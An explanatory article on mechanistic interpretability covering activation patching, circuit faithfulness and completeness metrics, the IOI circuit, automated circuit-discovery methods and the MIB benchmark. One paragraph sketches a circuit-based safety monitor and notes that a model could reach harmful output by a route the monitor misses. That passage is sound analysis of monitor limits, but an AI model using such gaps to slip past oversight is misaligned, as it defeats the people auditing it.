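# How to judge which components of a neural network are essential

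## What does it mean for part of a network to be essential?

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that explains what a neural network does by describing the computations inside it. A neural network is a large arithmetical procedure whose numerical settings, called weights, come from training on data, so its designers have far more control over how it learns than over what it learns. Researchers usually explain a behaviour by identifying a few parts of the network as producing it and the rest as contributing little. The behaviour may be as minor as finishing a sentence with the right name or as consequential as refusing a dangerous request.

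Checking whether a list of essential parts is correct is harder than it looks, partly because researchers can mean several different things when they call a part "essential", "important" or "responsible". An experiment can support one of these meanings without testing the others. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, found that most studies evaluated their results ad hoc and often left the basic units of explanation undefined.

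### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information from one token's position to another's, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Attention heads and MLPs do not replace the vector. They add to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step for layer $\ell$ as follows, leaving out some rescaling:

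$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$, $\mathrm{Attn}_\ell$ is the summed output of that layer's heads, and $\mathrm{MLP}_\ell$ is the output of its MLP. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the sum into one raw score, or logit, for each possible next token.

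Because the heads and MLPs in a transformer add their outputs to a running sum, a researcher can easily isolate one head's contribution and subtract or replace it. But the parts still depend on each other, because every later head and MLP takes that sum as its input. A change in layer 2 therefore alters what all the following layers compute.

A neuron is a single number within one of these vectors. Early work found some neurons that each represented one recognisable thing, but many neurons respond strongly to several unrelated concepts. Much of the field has therefore moved to studying features. A feature is a direction in activation space (in effect, a weighted combination of neurons) that researchers take to represent one property of the input. They often find features with a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large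 dictionary. Papers also use the term more loosely. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, directions and circuit nodes among the things that papers call features.

A component is any part of the network that a researcher can intervene on, such as an attention head, a layer block, a neuron, a feature, or a connection between them. Its activation is the number or vector it produces on a given input. A circuit is a subset of components that researchers propose as the mechanism behind a behaviour. Barez and colleagues describe a small example that Elhage and colleagues found in 2021 in a transformer with two layers and no MLPs. Given the sequence A B C A B, the model predicts C. An attention head in the first layer copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of C also holds a trace of B. At the second B, a head in the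 second layer matches B to that trace and raises the score of C. The circuit consists of those two heads and the connection between them.

### Interventions and patching

To find out whether a component matters, researchers change its activation and let the rest of the computation run on. This is an intervention. Mueller and colleagues express its result as an indirect effect:

$$\mathrm{IE} = m(x \mid z = z_1) - m(x \mid \mathrm{do}(z = z_2))$$

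The input is $x$, the component's activation is $z$, its normal value is $z_1$, and the value the researcher forces on it is $z_2$. The output measure is $m$, commonly the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for the correct answer minus its raw score for a chosen wrong answer.

Ablation is an intervention that overwrites a component's activation so that it no longer carries its normal signal. Zero ablation replaces the activation with zeros, mean ablation replaces it with its average over many inputs, and resample ablation replaces it with its value on some other input.

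Activation patching copies an activation from a run on one input into a run on another and measures the change in output. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs the Colosseum prompt with one MLP's output replaced by the saved version and checks how far the scores move from "Rome" towards "Paris". Repeating this for every MLP shows where information about the landmark matters. The method detects only what differs between the two prompts. Both are in English and state where something is, so a component that handles English grammar will carry much the same signal in both runs, and swapping its output will change little.

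Patching can go in either direction between a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt, on which it does not.

- Noising puts a corrupted activation into the clean run. If the behaviour breaks, the clean activation was necessary to maintain it.
- Denoising puts a clean activation into the corrupted run. If the behaviour returns, the clean activation was sufficient to restore it.

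*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, attaches the same two labels to the two directions. Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy case to show that the two directions can give opposite results, so they are not simply one experiment run forwards and backwards. In that case, components A and B both feed a third component, C, which determines the output.

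| How C depends on A and B | Noise A alone | Denoise A alone |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B | Behaviour breaks | Behaviour stays lost |
| C needs either A or B | Behaviour survives | Behaviour returns |

A researcher will miss A and B by only denoising if C needs both, or by only noising if either is enough for C.

A second toy case shows that a component can be sufficient to restore a behaviour even though it depends on other components. A model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the score of "Prize". With random words as the corrupted prompt, noising the head, the neuron or either word's input vector breaks the behaviour. Denoising the neuron alone restores it, but denoising any one of the others alone does not. The head is still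 part of the mechanism, because the neuron's clean value already contains the result of the head's computation, and patching in that value restores the head's contribution too.

### Four claims in one word

He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) use a supermarket cash register to explain how one machine can be described by its task, its procedure or its hardware. The same example can distinguish four meanings of "essential". Suppose the behaviour of interest is showing the right total for a basket of goods. The register has a barcode scanner, a keypad for typing in prices by hand, an adding unit, a display, a power supply, a cash drawer, and a beeper that sounds whenever an item goes through.

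A component's activity during a task gives some reason to suspect that it is essential, but does little to establish it. A cash register's beeper is active at every sale, and someone who recorded it could even work out how many items were in the basket, yet the total stays the same when the beeper is disconnected. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes information that is present in a system from information that the system uses, and cites evidence for this distinction from both brains and networks. In human vision, Grootswagers and colleagues (2018) could decode an object's category from activity across broad parts of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicted how people categorised the object. In language models, Ravichander and colleagues (2021) found that the models encoded linguistic properties that the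 training task did not require.

**The component is necessary.** The behaviour fails when the component is gone. The adding unit passes this test, and so does the power supply. Barez and colleagues give necessity a score, the share of performance that ablation destroys:

$$\text{Necessity} = 1 - \frac{\text{performance with the component ablated}}{\text{normal performance}}$$

If removing a component lowers the logit difference from 4 to 1, its necessity is 0.75. This score holds only under stated conditions. A cash register's scanner, for example, is necessary only if the cashier is not allowed to type in prices. The score also depends on how the component is removed. Cutting the power supply stops the register, but replacing its current with the current from another customer's sale does nothing, because the current is the same for every sale.

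**The component is sufficient.** The behaviour survives, or can be induced, with only the component's normal signal present. Suppose that a register has rung up the wrong basket, and a technician feeds its display the output of an adding unit that has rung up the right one. The right total appears. An adding unit lying on a table would show nobody a total, so sufficiency always presupposes that the machinery downstream still works. For a whole circuit, researchers usually ablate everything outside it and measure what remains:

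$$\text{Sufficiency} = \frac{\text{performance with all else ablated}}{\text{normal performance}}$$

A circuit that retains 3.6 of the full model's logit difference of 4 scores 0.9. Much of the literature treats a measure of this kind as the test of a circuit's faithfulness, but *Slaying the Hydra* (2026), a paper on circuit discovery, points out that retained performance does not establish how far the intact model depends on the circuit. For example, a cash register's keypad, adding unit, display and power supply are together sufficient to produce a right total. But on an ordinary day the cashier scans every item, so removing the keypad would not change the totals.

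**The component is specific to the task.** Removing it harms this behaviour and leaves others intact. Without its adding unit, a cash register can't produce totals, but the drawer still opens and the scanner still beeps. Without power, the drawer won't open either, so the power supply is necessary for totals but not specific to them. Barez and colleagues score specificity as the size of the effect on the target behaviour divided by the summed sizes of the effects on all the behaviours tested, including the target. This score means little without the list of behaviours tested, because it changes with the number of controls. If an ablation lowers the target by 3 points and each of two control behaviours by half a point, the component scores 3/4. With ten more controls that also lose half a point each, it scores 1/3, and with no controls it would get the maximum score of 1.

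*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites 2024 work by Shi and colleagues and by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso for the finding that many published circuits in real networks fail strict tests of sufficiency and necessity.

A component might satisfy all four claims and still be unexplained. Hu and colleagues separate causal relevance, which means that changing a component changes the behaviour, from causal role, which is the operation the component performs. Removing the adding unit ruins the total, but so does cutting the wire from the unit to the display, even though the wire does no arithmetic. To tell the two apart, a technician must predict which other quantities should change, and how.

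### What would count as an independent standard

Interpretability researchers risk circular reasoning when they use a score to find components and then use the same score to defend the result. Suppose a technician removes a cash register's parts one at a time and lists the five whose removal changes the total most. If the technician then defends the list by showing that removing those five changes the total, the claim is true but adds almost nothing to the procedure that produced the list.

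An independent standard is a test of importance that meets three requirements.

1. The researcher fixes the test, including what counts as passing, before the search begins. Otherwise it is easy to try several measures and sets of prompts and report the kindest. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the choice of output measure alone can significantly change how a patching result reads.
2. The test does not reuse the search's own score. A search that maximises some quantity will tend to return components on which that quantity is high, for good reasons or bad.
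3. The test can reject the result. There must be some outcome that would make the researcher withdraw the list. If random sets of components of the same size pass as well, a pass is worth nothing.

A second round of experiments does not necessarily satisfy all of these conditions. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish exploratory patching, which generates a hypothesis about a circuit, from confirmatory patching, which noises everything outside the proposed circuit on a wider range of prompts. A confirmatory experiment can fail. But if the search also selected components by how well performance survived noising, the confirmatory experiment tests the circuit on new prompts using the same measure that selected it.

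*MechRL* (2026), which trains agents by reward to search for circuits, comes closer. It acknowledges that a circuit can score high on faithfulness and still be an artefact of the reward, and it adds three checks. It compares the circuit with components that human researchers had earlier identified for the same behaviour, it ablates the circuit to see whether the behaviour collapses, and it substitutes random subgraphs of the same size. The comparison with human findings is the most independent of these, because people found those components without the agents' reward. It is available only where someone has already published a circuit, and it is only as good as that circuit. (What *MechRL* calls specificity is the check against random subgraphs. It concerns whether these particular connections matter, and has no bearing on whether they serve other tasks.)

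The standard matters most when someone means to act on an explanation. Auditors have reason to look inside AI models, because two models can give the same answers on a test through different computations, and one may fail outside the test. Barez and colleagues sketch a monitor that tracks a circuit as the model generates text, and would stop the output if, for example, features for explosives began to drive features for a chemical ingredient. If those features are merely active, the monitor will stop harmless text. If they are sufficient but not necessary, the model can produce the harmful text by another route that the monitor doesn't detect.

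Editing a model without affecting its other behaviour requires evidence that the edited part is specific to the target behaviour, as well as sufficient for it. ROME, a 2022 method for changing a single fact in a language model, corrupts a prompt, restores one MLP activation at a time, and rewrites weights in the layer whose restoration best brings back the old answer. This is denoising, so the choice of layer rests on evidence of sufficiency. Barez and colleagues report that early methods of this family substantially damaged models' general capabilities, as would be expected if the edited parts also serve other tasks, though a crude change to the right weights could do the same. Barez and colleagues also caution that a mechanism can survive causal testing and still not give reliable control over the behaviour. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit that compares circuit-guided interventions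 with those guided by conventional ways of selecting components, reports that the circuits made a difference over matched baselines in some cases but not in others.

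## How do researchers now decide which components matter?

Researchers traced early circuits in language models by hand, and most automated methods speed up parts of the same procedure. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known example, a circuit in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. The model is tiny by current standards, but the circuit still matters because the paper documents each decision the researchers made and many later papers use the circuit as a reference.

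### Tracing a circuit by hand

Wang and colleagues studied how the model completes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, and the plausible wrong answer is "John", the subject. This task is called indirect-object identification (IOI). They generated sentences from 15 templates and measured the logit difference between the two names. Across 100,000 sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the model gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

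For contrast, Wang and colleagues filled the same templates with three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Paul gave a drink to". These sentences keep the grammar but have no single right answer. To ablate a head, they replaced its activation with its average over the three-name sentences. Averaging over the original sentences would have removed too little, because each of them repeats a name and the average would still carry the signal that a name has occurred twice.

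Wang and colleagues searched backwards from the output. To test whether a head affected the output directly, they ran the model on an original sentence but replaced that head's output with its output from a three-name sentence. They let the change travel only through the residual stream and the MLPs, and held every other head at its original value. They call this path patching. Patching three late heads lowered the logit difference sharply, and patching two others raised it. They then looked for earlier heads that influenced the first three, and kept working back towards the input.

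The finished circuit has 26 heads in seven groups. A head "attends" to a position when it gives a large weight to the information it copies from that position.

| Group | Heads | Operation in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Copy a trace of the first "John" to the next position |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and pass on its position |
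| Induction heads | 4 | Pass on the same position by matching the trace left by the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Carry that signal to the end of the sentence and turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name-mover heads | 3 | Attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and raise its score |
| Negative name-mover heads | 2 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its score |
| Backup name-mover heads | 8 | Do little normally, but take over when the name movers are ablated |

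Some of the experiments tested what a group does as well as whether it matters. For example, Wang and colleagues suspected that the S-inhibition heads carry two signals, one for the position of the first "John" and one for the name itself. They built sentences that reversed or scrambled each signal, and patched the four heads' outputs from those sentences into normal runs. Scrambling the name signal lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to 2.45. Reversing the position signal lowered it to −0.99, and reversing both lowered it to −3.16, so the logit for "John" was now higher by almost as much as the logit for "Mary" had been. These results are good evidence that the heads play a particular causal role, which a list of important heads would not have shown.

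### Scoring a circuit

Wang and colleagues scored the circuit on three criteria. Let $F$ be the average logit difference, $M$ the full model and $C$ the circuit. They ran $C$ by ablating every head outside it.

Faithfulness was the gap between the full model's performance and the circuit's, $|F(M) - F(C)|$, so smaller was better. The gap was 0.46, or 13% of the full model's 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of the performance. However, a smaller circuit of 13 heads, without the backup heads, the negative heads and several minor ones, had a gap of only 0.1. Anyone judging by faithfulness alone would therefore have chosen a circuit that left out half the heads.

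The completeness criterion is meant to catch such omissions. For every subset $K$ of the circuit, removing $K$ should do the same to the circuit as to the full model:

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)| \approx 0$$

Suppose a proposed circuit for the cash register includes the scanner but not the keypad. The circuit is faithful because it gives the right total. If we remove the scanner from both the circuit and the full register, the circuit fails but the register still works using the keypad. This difference shows that the circuit is missing a part.

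Wang and colleagues could not test every subset of the circuit's 26 heads, so they sampled. When they removed random subsets or whole groups, the gaps stayed small. When they built subsets head by head to make the gap as large as possible, it reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, so the full circuit is incomplete by the hardest of their tests. The 13-head circuit did worse than the full circuit on random subsets and groups, but about equally badly on the targeted search.

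Minimality asks whether every head in the circuit earns its place. For each head $v$, there should be some subset $K$ of the other heads such that removing $v$ on top of $K$ makes a clear difference:

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)| \gg 0$$

All 26 heads changed the score by at least 1% of the original logit difference. The test is lenient because the researcher may pick a different $K$ for each head. Two backup heads passed by moving the score from 0.45 to 0.41 after Wang and colleagues had removed all the name movers and negative heads.

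Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a failure. The circuit works by detecting the repeated name, so they expected the model to make more errors when a sentence repeats both names. The model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one in 23% of such sentences, compared with 0.7% normally and 0.4% when the added sentence repeated the subject instead. The researchers concede that someone could have found these examples without the circuit.

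Later papers usually turn faithfulness into a ratio. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, define it as

$$\text{Faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the output measure and $\varnothing$ is the empty circuit, that is, the model with every component ablated. Suppose that the full model has a logit difference of 3.0, the fully ablated model 0.5, and the circuit 2.5. The faithfulness is (2.5 − 0.5) / (3.0 − 0.5), or 0.8. Subtracting the empty circuit's score matters because an ablated model may still favour the right answer slightly, and the circuit should get no credit for that.

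The ratio can exceed 1, because some components make the right answer less likely and a circuit that omits them can outperform the full model. If the circuit in the example had scored 3.5, its faithfulness would be 1.2, which is as far from matching the model as 0.8. When Wang and colleagues removed the two negative name movers from the IOI circuit, its unnormalised logit difference rose to 4.07, above the full model's 3.56.

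"Completeness" has acquired a second meaning as well. Marks and colleagues use it for the faithfulness of everything outside the circuit:

$$\text{Completeness}(C) = \frac{m(M \setminus C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here the researcher ablates the circuit and measures how much performance the rest of the network retains. A more complete circuit has a lower score, and the ideal is 0. If ablating the circuit in the example left a logit difference of 0.75, the score would be 0.25 / 2.5, or 0.1. This is the case of the 2022 definition in which $K$ is the whole circuit. It takes much less compute than the full definition, but it skips all the smaller subsets, including those on which the IOI circuit failed.

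### Automating the search

Finding circuits with path patching took a great deal of human effort, and researchers have since automated much of that work. But working out what the components do still largely requires human analysis, according to *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026).

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, observed that researchers generally chose a behaviour, prompts and a metric, then chose the units in which to describe the network, and then patched repeatedly to strip away what was unnecessary. They automated the patching with an algorithm called ACDC, which removes connections greedily:

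1. Start with the whole network as the circuit, and set a threshold $\tau$.
2. Go to the component nearest the output. Pick one of its incoming connections and overwrite the signal on it with the signal from the contrast prompt.
3. Measure how far the output has moved from the full model's, using KL divergence, a measure of the distance between two probability distributions that is zero when they are identical. If the removal adds less than $\tau$ to the divergence, leave the connection out for good. Otherwise restore it.
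4. Repeat for each incoming connection, then for each earlier component, until the search reaches the input.

Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on GPT-2 small, using a task in which the model must complete a phrase like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. On IOI, it recovered the negative heads only at very small thresholds. The order of testing can also affect which connections ACDC keeps, because it never revisits a decision. If either of two connections is enough on its own, ACDC discards the one it tests first and keeps the other.

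ACDC is slow because each test requires another run of the model. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced the tests with an estimate. A gradient is the rate at which the output measure changes as an activation changes, and one backward pass through the network yields the gradients for all connections together. Their method, edge attribution patching (EAP), multiplies the gradient by the size of the change that patching would make:

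$$\Delta L \approx (e_{\text{contrast}} - e_{\text{clean}})^\top \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial e_{\text{clean}}}$$

Here $e$ is the activation on a connection and $L$ is the output measure. EAP needs two forward passes and one backward pass for the whole network. It then ranks the connections by the absolute value of the estimate and keeps the top $k$.

Syed and colleagues compared EAP's estimates with the true patching effects in a small model that completes Python documentation, and found a weak relationship ($R^2 = 0.27$). Yet EAP matched the published circuits better than ACDC did on two of their three tasks. They found this surprising because EAP only approximates the patching that ACDC uses.

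One cause of error is that a gradient describes only how the score changes near the clean activation. Suppose the output score equals the activation up to a maximum of 1. The clean activation is 3 and the contrast activation is 0, so patching lowers the score from 1 to 0. The score is flat at 3, so the gradient there is zero and EAP estimates no effect. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) addressed this with EAP-IG, which averages the gradient at several points between the contrast input and the clean one (IG stands for integrated gradients). With five steps, the points are 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3.0. The gradient is 1 at the lowest point and 0 at the others, so the average is 0.2 and the estimated effect is 0.2 × (0 − 3), or −0.6. The true effect is −1, and more steps would bring the estimate closer. For real models, Hanna and colleagues settled on five steps,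 blending the contrast and clean input embeddings (the vectors that represent the tokens at the start).

"Have Faith in Faithfulness" compared EAP and EAP-IG on six tasks, aiming for circuits that contained 1–2% of the model's connections and recovered at least 85% of its performance. EAP-IG's circuits were more faithful than EAP's on many of the tasks, even though both methods found mostly the same components as exact interventions had.

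Other methods use training to select the components. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar et al., 2024) freezes the model's weights and attaches to each connection a trainable number between 0 and 1, called a mask. At 1 the connection carries its clean signal, at 0 it carries a replacement, and in between it carries a blend. Training adjusts all the masks together to bring as many as possible to 0 while keeping the output close to the full model's. After training, the researcher rounds the masks at a cut-off such as 0.5, and the connections with a mask of 1 form the circuit.

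Mask training can find connections that matter only in combination, which a method that scores each one separately may miss. But it also has more freedom to find a network that performs the task but isn't the one the model uses. Conmy and colleagues tested an older mask method on reset networks, which lack the trained model's ability to do the task. The method still had some success, especially when they replaced activations with zeros, and they took this as a sign that it is somewhat prone to finding circuits that don't exist. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) combines the two approaches by using EAP to discard low-scoring connections and then training a mask on the rest. The EAP cut-off has to be loose enough to keep components such as the S-inhibition heads, which can score low individually.

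### Choosing features and neurons

Attention heads and MLPs are large units that often serve several purposes, so Marks and colleagues looked for circuits made of features instead. They ran sparse autoencoders at many points in two models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and treated each feature as a component. The part of each activation that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct became an extra "error" component. They ran pairs of prompts such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", used integrated gradients to estimate each feature's effect on the choice between singular and plural verbs, and kept every feature whose average effect exceeded a threshold. They selected connections between features in a similar way.

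Marks and colleagues found that about 100 features and error components explained most of Pythia's performance on verb agreement, and about 500 explained most of Gemma's. When they used neurons instead of features, they needed about 1,500 for Pythia and 50,000 for Gemma to explain half of the performance. This comparison somewhat favors features, because each error component is a whole vector, and removing the error components in the residual stream severely damaged performance.

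Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that the gap between neurons and features came largely from the choice of neurons. Earlier comparisons had used the numbers in an MLP's output vector as neurons. Arora and colleagues instead used the numbers inside the MLP, before its last matrix multiplication, and got circuits about 100 times smaller in Llama 3.1 8B. Features still had a small advantage until the researchers also changed the scoring method from integrated gradients to RelP. RelP treats the network's non-linear steps as linear while it computes the gradients, and takes one backward pass where their version of integrated gradients took ten. With both changes, about 200 neurons gave near-perfect faithfulness and completeness (as Marks and colleagues define them) on the same verb-agreement benchmark.

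This test is narrow, with four templated tasks and 40 held-out pairs per task, though Arora and colleagues report supporting results in two Gemma models. It still shows that a mechanism's apparent size can change by a factor of 100 when the researcher reads the same MLP at a different point.

### Ranking the methods

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*) to compare the many methods for picking components. It covers IOI, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions from the ARC dataset, in four models of up to 8 billion parameters. A fifth model, from the InterpBench project, has a known IOI circuit built into it. Final scores come from a private test set.

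MIB asks each method for circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the connections up to all of them, and plots faithfulness against size. It reads two scores from the curve:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\, dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\, dk$$

Here $f$ is the normalised faithfulness and $C_k$ is the circuit that keeps a proportion $k$ of the connections. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) measures how well the circuits do the task, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how far the circuits' behaviour is from the model's, and 0 is best. The two metrics can rank methods differently. Suppose one method's circuits have a faithfulness of 1.5 at every size up to half the network and 1 beyond that, while another's have 0.9 and 1 over the same ranges. The overperforming method scores better on CPR (1.25 against 0.95) but worse on CMD (0.25 against 0.05).

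Some of the CMD scores, all with activations from contrast prompts as the replacement, were as follows.

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| EAP-IG (blended inputs) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
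| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.60 |

EAP-IG with blended inputs did best on average on both CMD and CPR. Circuits built from whole components did badly, partly because MIB counts each component as all of its outgoing connections, so these circuits can't be small. Information flow routes, which measures how similar one component's output is to another's input without intervening on the model, was usually better than chance but well behind the best methods. On Qwen, exact patching did much worse than the gradient methods that approximate it. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this is because they could only run it on fewer examples, and because the effects of removing connections one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many together.

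A second track of MIB tests whether a method has found where a model stores a particular variable, such as the carried 1 in "17 + 25". The researcher replaces the activation at the supposed location with the one from "30 + 47", where nothing carries. If the location is right, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. Sparse-autoencoder features did no better than plain neurons in this track. On the easier ARC questions in Llama 3.1, swaps aimed at the answer variable had the predicted result 74% of the time with features and 85% with neurons, averaged over layers. Distributed alignment search, which learns directions by maximising this success rate on training examples, reached 88%.

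Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, describe a later round, in which three teams entered eight circuit-finding methods. Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, averaged the scores from three versions of EAP and a learned mask. This raised CPR on IOI in GPT-2 small to 2.43, from 1.85 for EAP-IG with blended inputs. They also claim the best CMD on the leaderboard, but the margin is slight. Their method and an existing version of EAP-IG both average 0.03 on the three combinations of task and model that Mondorf's team entered. Nikankin and colleagues discarded connections whose estimated effect changed sign when they resampled the training data, and reached a CMD of 0.01 or 0.02 on IOI in GPT-2, Qwen and Llama. But their method did worse than EAP-IG with blended inputs on multiple-choice questions in Llama, scoring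 0.45 against 0.14.

The highest CPR that Arad and colleagues report is 3.20, for EAP-IG on IOI in Gemma-2. Measured from the empty circuit, its circuits favored the right answer about three times as strongly as the full model did, on average. EAP-IG also has a CMD of 0.04 on the same task and model. An average faithfulness of 3.20 implies an average distance from 1 of at least 2.2, so the method must have produced different circuits for the two measures. Hanna and colleagues describe how this can happen. Keeping the connections with the most positive scores gives a better-performing circuit, while ranking connections by the absolute size of their scores retains those that hurt performance.

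### The choices along the way

A researcher who reports a circuit has made at least six decisions that affect which components appear in it.

- The task, and the prompts that represent it. Researchers favour sharply defined behaviours that the model already performs well. MIB's organisers, for example, concentrate on combinations of model and task with an accuracy of at least 75%.
- The contrast. Wang and colleagues replaced all the names in a sentence, while Hanna and colleagues changed only the second "John" to a third name. Both call the task IOI, but the prompts isolate different information. What to put in place of a removed activation is a related decision.
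- The metric. ACDC recovered the published IOI circuit better with KL divergence than with logit difference, and did well on the Python task with that task's own metric.
- The unit. Wang and colleagues intervened only on attention heads and let the MLPs run normally. When they ablated every MLP after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task, so their 26 heads are not sufficient without the MLPs.
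- The threshold for inclusion. Wang and colleagues kept backup heads with an effect above 2%, and describe the choice of eight as arbitrary.
- The size of the final circuit. Hanna and colleagues wanted at least 85% of the model's performance. For a case study in Pythia-70M, Marks and colleagues wanted few enough components to label by hand, and settled on a circuit of 86 with a faithfulness of 0.21.

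## Why is there no outside check on those decisions?

After making those decisions, a researcher has no answer key to check the resulting circuit against. Someone who builds a spam filter can test it on emails that people have already labelled. But nobody has labelled the components that a trained language model uses to complete a sentence, except in a few artificial cases. Researchers therefore judge a circuit mostly by its faithfulness. In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) call the field's standards for judging explanations ad hoc.

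### The circle

Search methods such as ACDC and EAP select connections by how much removing them would change the output, and faithfulness measures much the same thing. A high faithfulness score therefore shows that the search worked as intended, but it is weaker evidence about how the model works, because any flaw in the measurement affects both the search and the score. Benchmarks such as MIB have the same problem, because a method can do well on them just by being good at raising the score.

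The usual remedy in machine learning is to test on data that the search has not seen, which removes one kind of error. Suppose a model has 1,000 components, none of which matters to a task, and chance variation in the prompts gives them measured effects that follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1. The ten highest-scoring components will have an average measured effect of about 0.26, but on new prompts their average will fall back to around zero. Neuroscientists have had the same problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), which argues for stricter statistics in interpretability research, cites work by Vul and colleagues on correlations between brain activity and behaviour that were inflated because the analyses were not independent.

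Testing on new prompts does not expose a systematic error. If overwriting a component disturbs the later layers regardless of what the component normally does, the same disturbance will make the component look important on every new prompt.

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested how well faithfulness scores identify the better of two circuits when no search has taken place. They took four published circuits, including the one for IOI, and made variants by swapping some of each circuit's components for outside ones, keeping its size the same. They measured each variant's faithfulness on 100 prompts, using KL divergence. Then they counted how often it gave the same answer as the full model on 100 new prompts (or, for a task about years, how often it gave a valid year). In 4% to 8% of pairs, the variant with the better faithfulness score did worse on the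 new prompts, by about 1 to 4 percentage points on average. Among circuits found by four automated methods, this happened in 13% to 24% of pairs.

Geng and colleagues acknowledge that some of these reversals are expected, since KL divergence depends on the probabilities of all possible answers, while the test on new prompts depends only on the top answer. Their experiment is also limited because they again ran each circuit with the rest of the network overwritten when testing on the new prompts, so the "better" circuit is only better under that intervention.

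A test on a different kind of prompt is harder to pass than a test on more prompts of the same kind. *CircuitKIT*, for example, pairs ordinary IOI sentences with two-sentence versions, and questions about cybersecurity with questions about biology. A circuit that relies on the quirks of one template will probably fail such a test. But the toolkit measures transfer with the same normalised faithfulness score that it uses elsewhere. Transfer is also uninformative if the circuit was poor to begin with. In one set of results from *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), EAP produced circuits for seven variants of IOI, and three of those circuits had negative faithfulness on the variant they came from.

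### Important compared with what?

Even a perfect measurement would not settle which components are important, because the answer depends on the comparison chosen. A match needs both striking and oxygen to light, but most people would say that the striking caused the flame and that the oxygen was a background condition. Philosophers call the problem of justifying such choices causal selection.

One answer is that an explanation compares what happened with some alternative. The match was surrounded by oxygen yesterday too, so oxygen can't explain why it lit today and not yesterday. But suppose a factory keeps oxygen out of a chamber where sparks are routine, and one day a seal leaks and a fire starts. The chemistry is the same, but the investigators will blame the oxygen because they are comparing that day with days when no oxygen got in.

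In activation patching, the contrast prompt supplies the comparison. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) tests year completion with the sentence "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19", and changes 1973 to 1901 in the contrast prompt. Patching can then detect a component that carries the "73", but it will miss one that only registers that the sentence calls for a year, because both prompts call for one. If the contrast prompt mentioned two villages instead of two years, that component might be among the most important.

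*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) formally defines faithfulness as $\Phi(G', G; x_0, x_1)$, where $G$ is the full network, $G'$ is the circuit, and $x_0$ is the contrast input. Because faithfulness depends on the contrast input, a claim that a circuit is "90% faithful" is incomplete until the researcher names that input.

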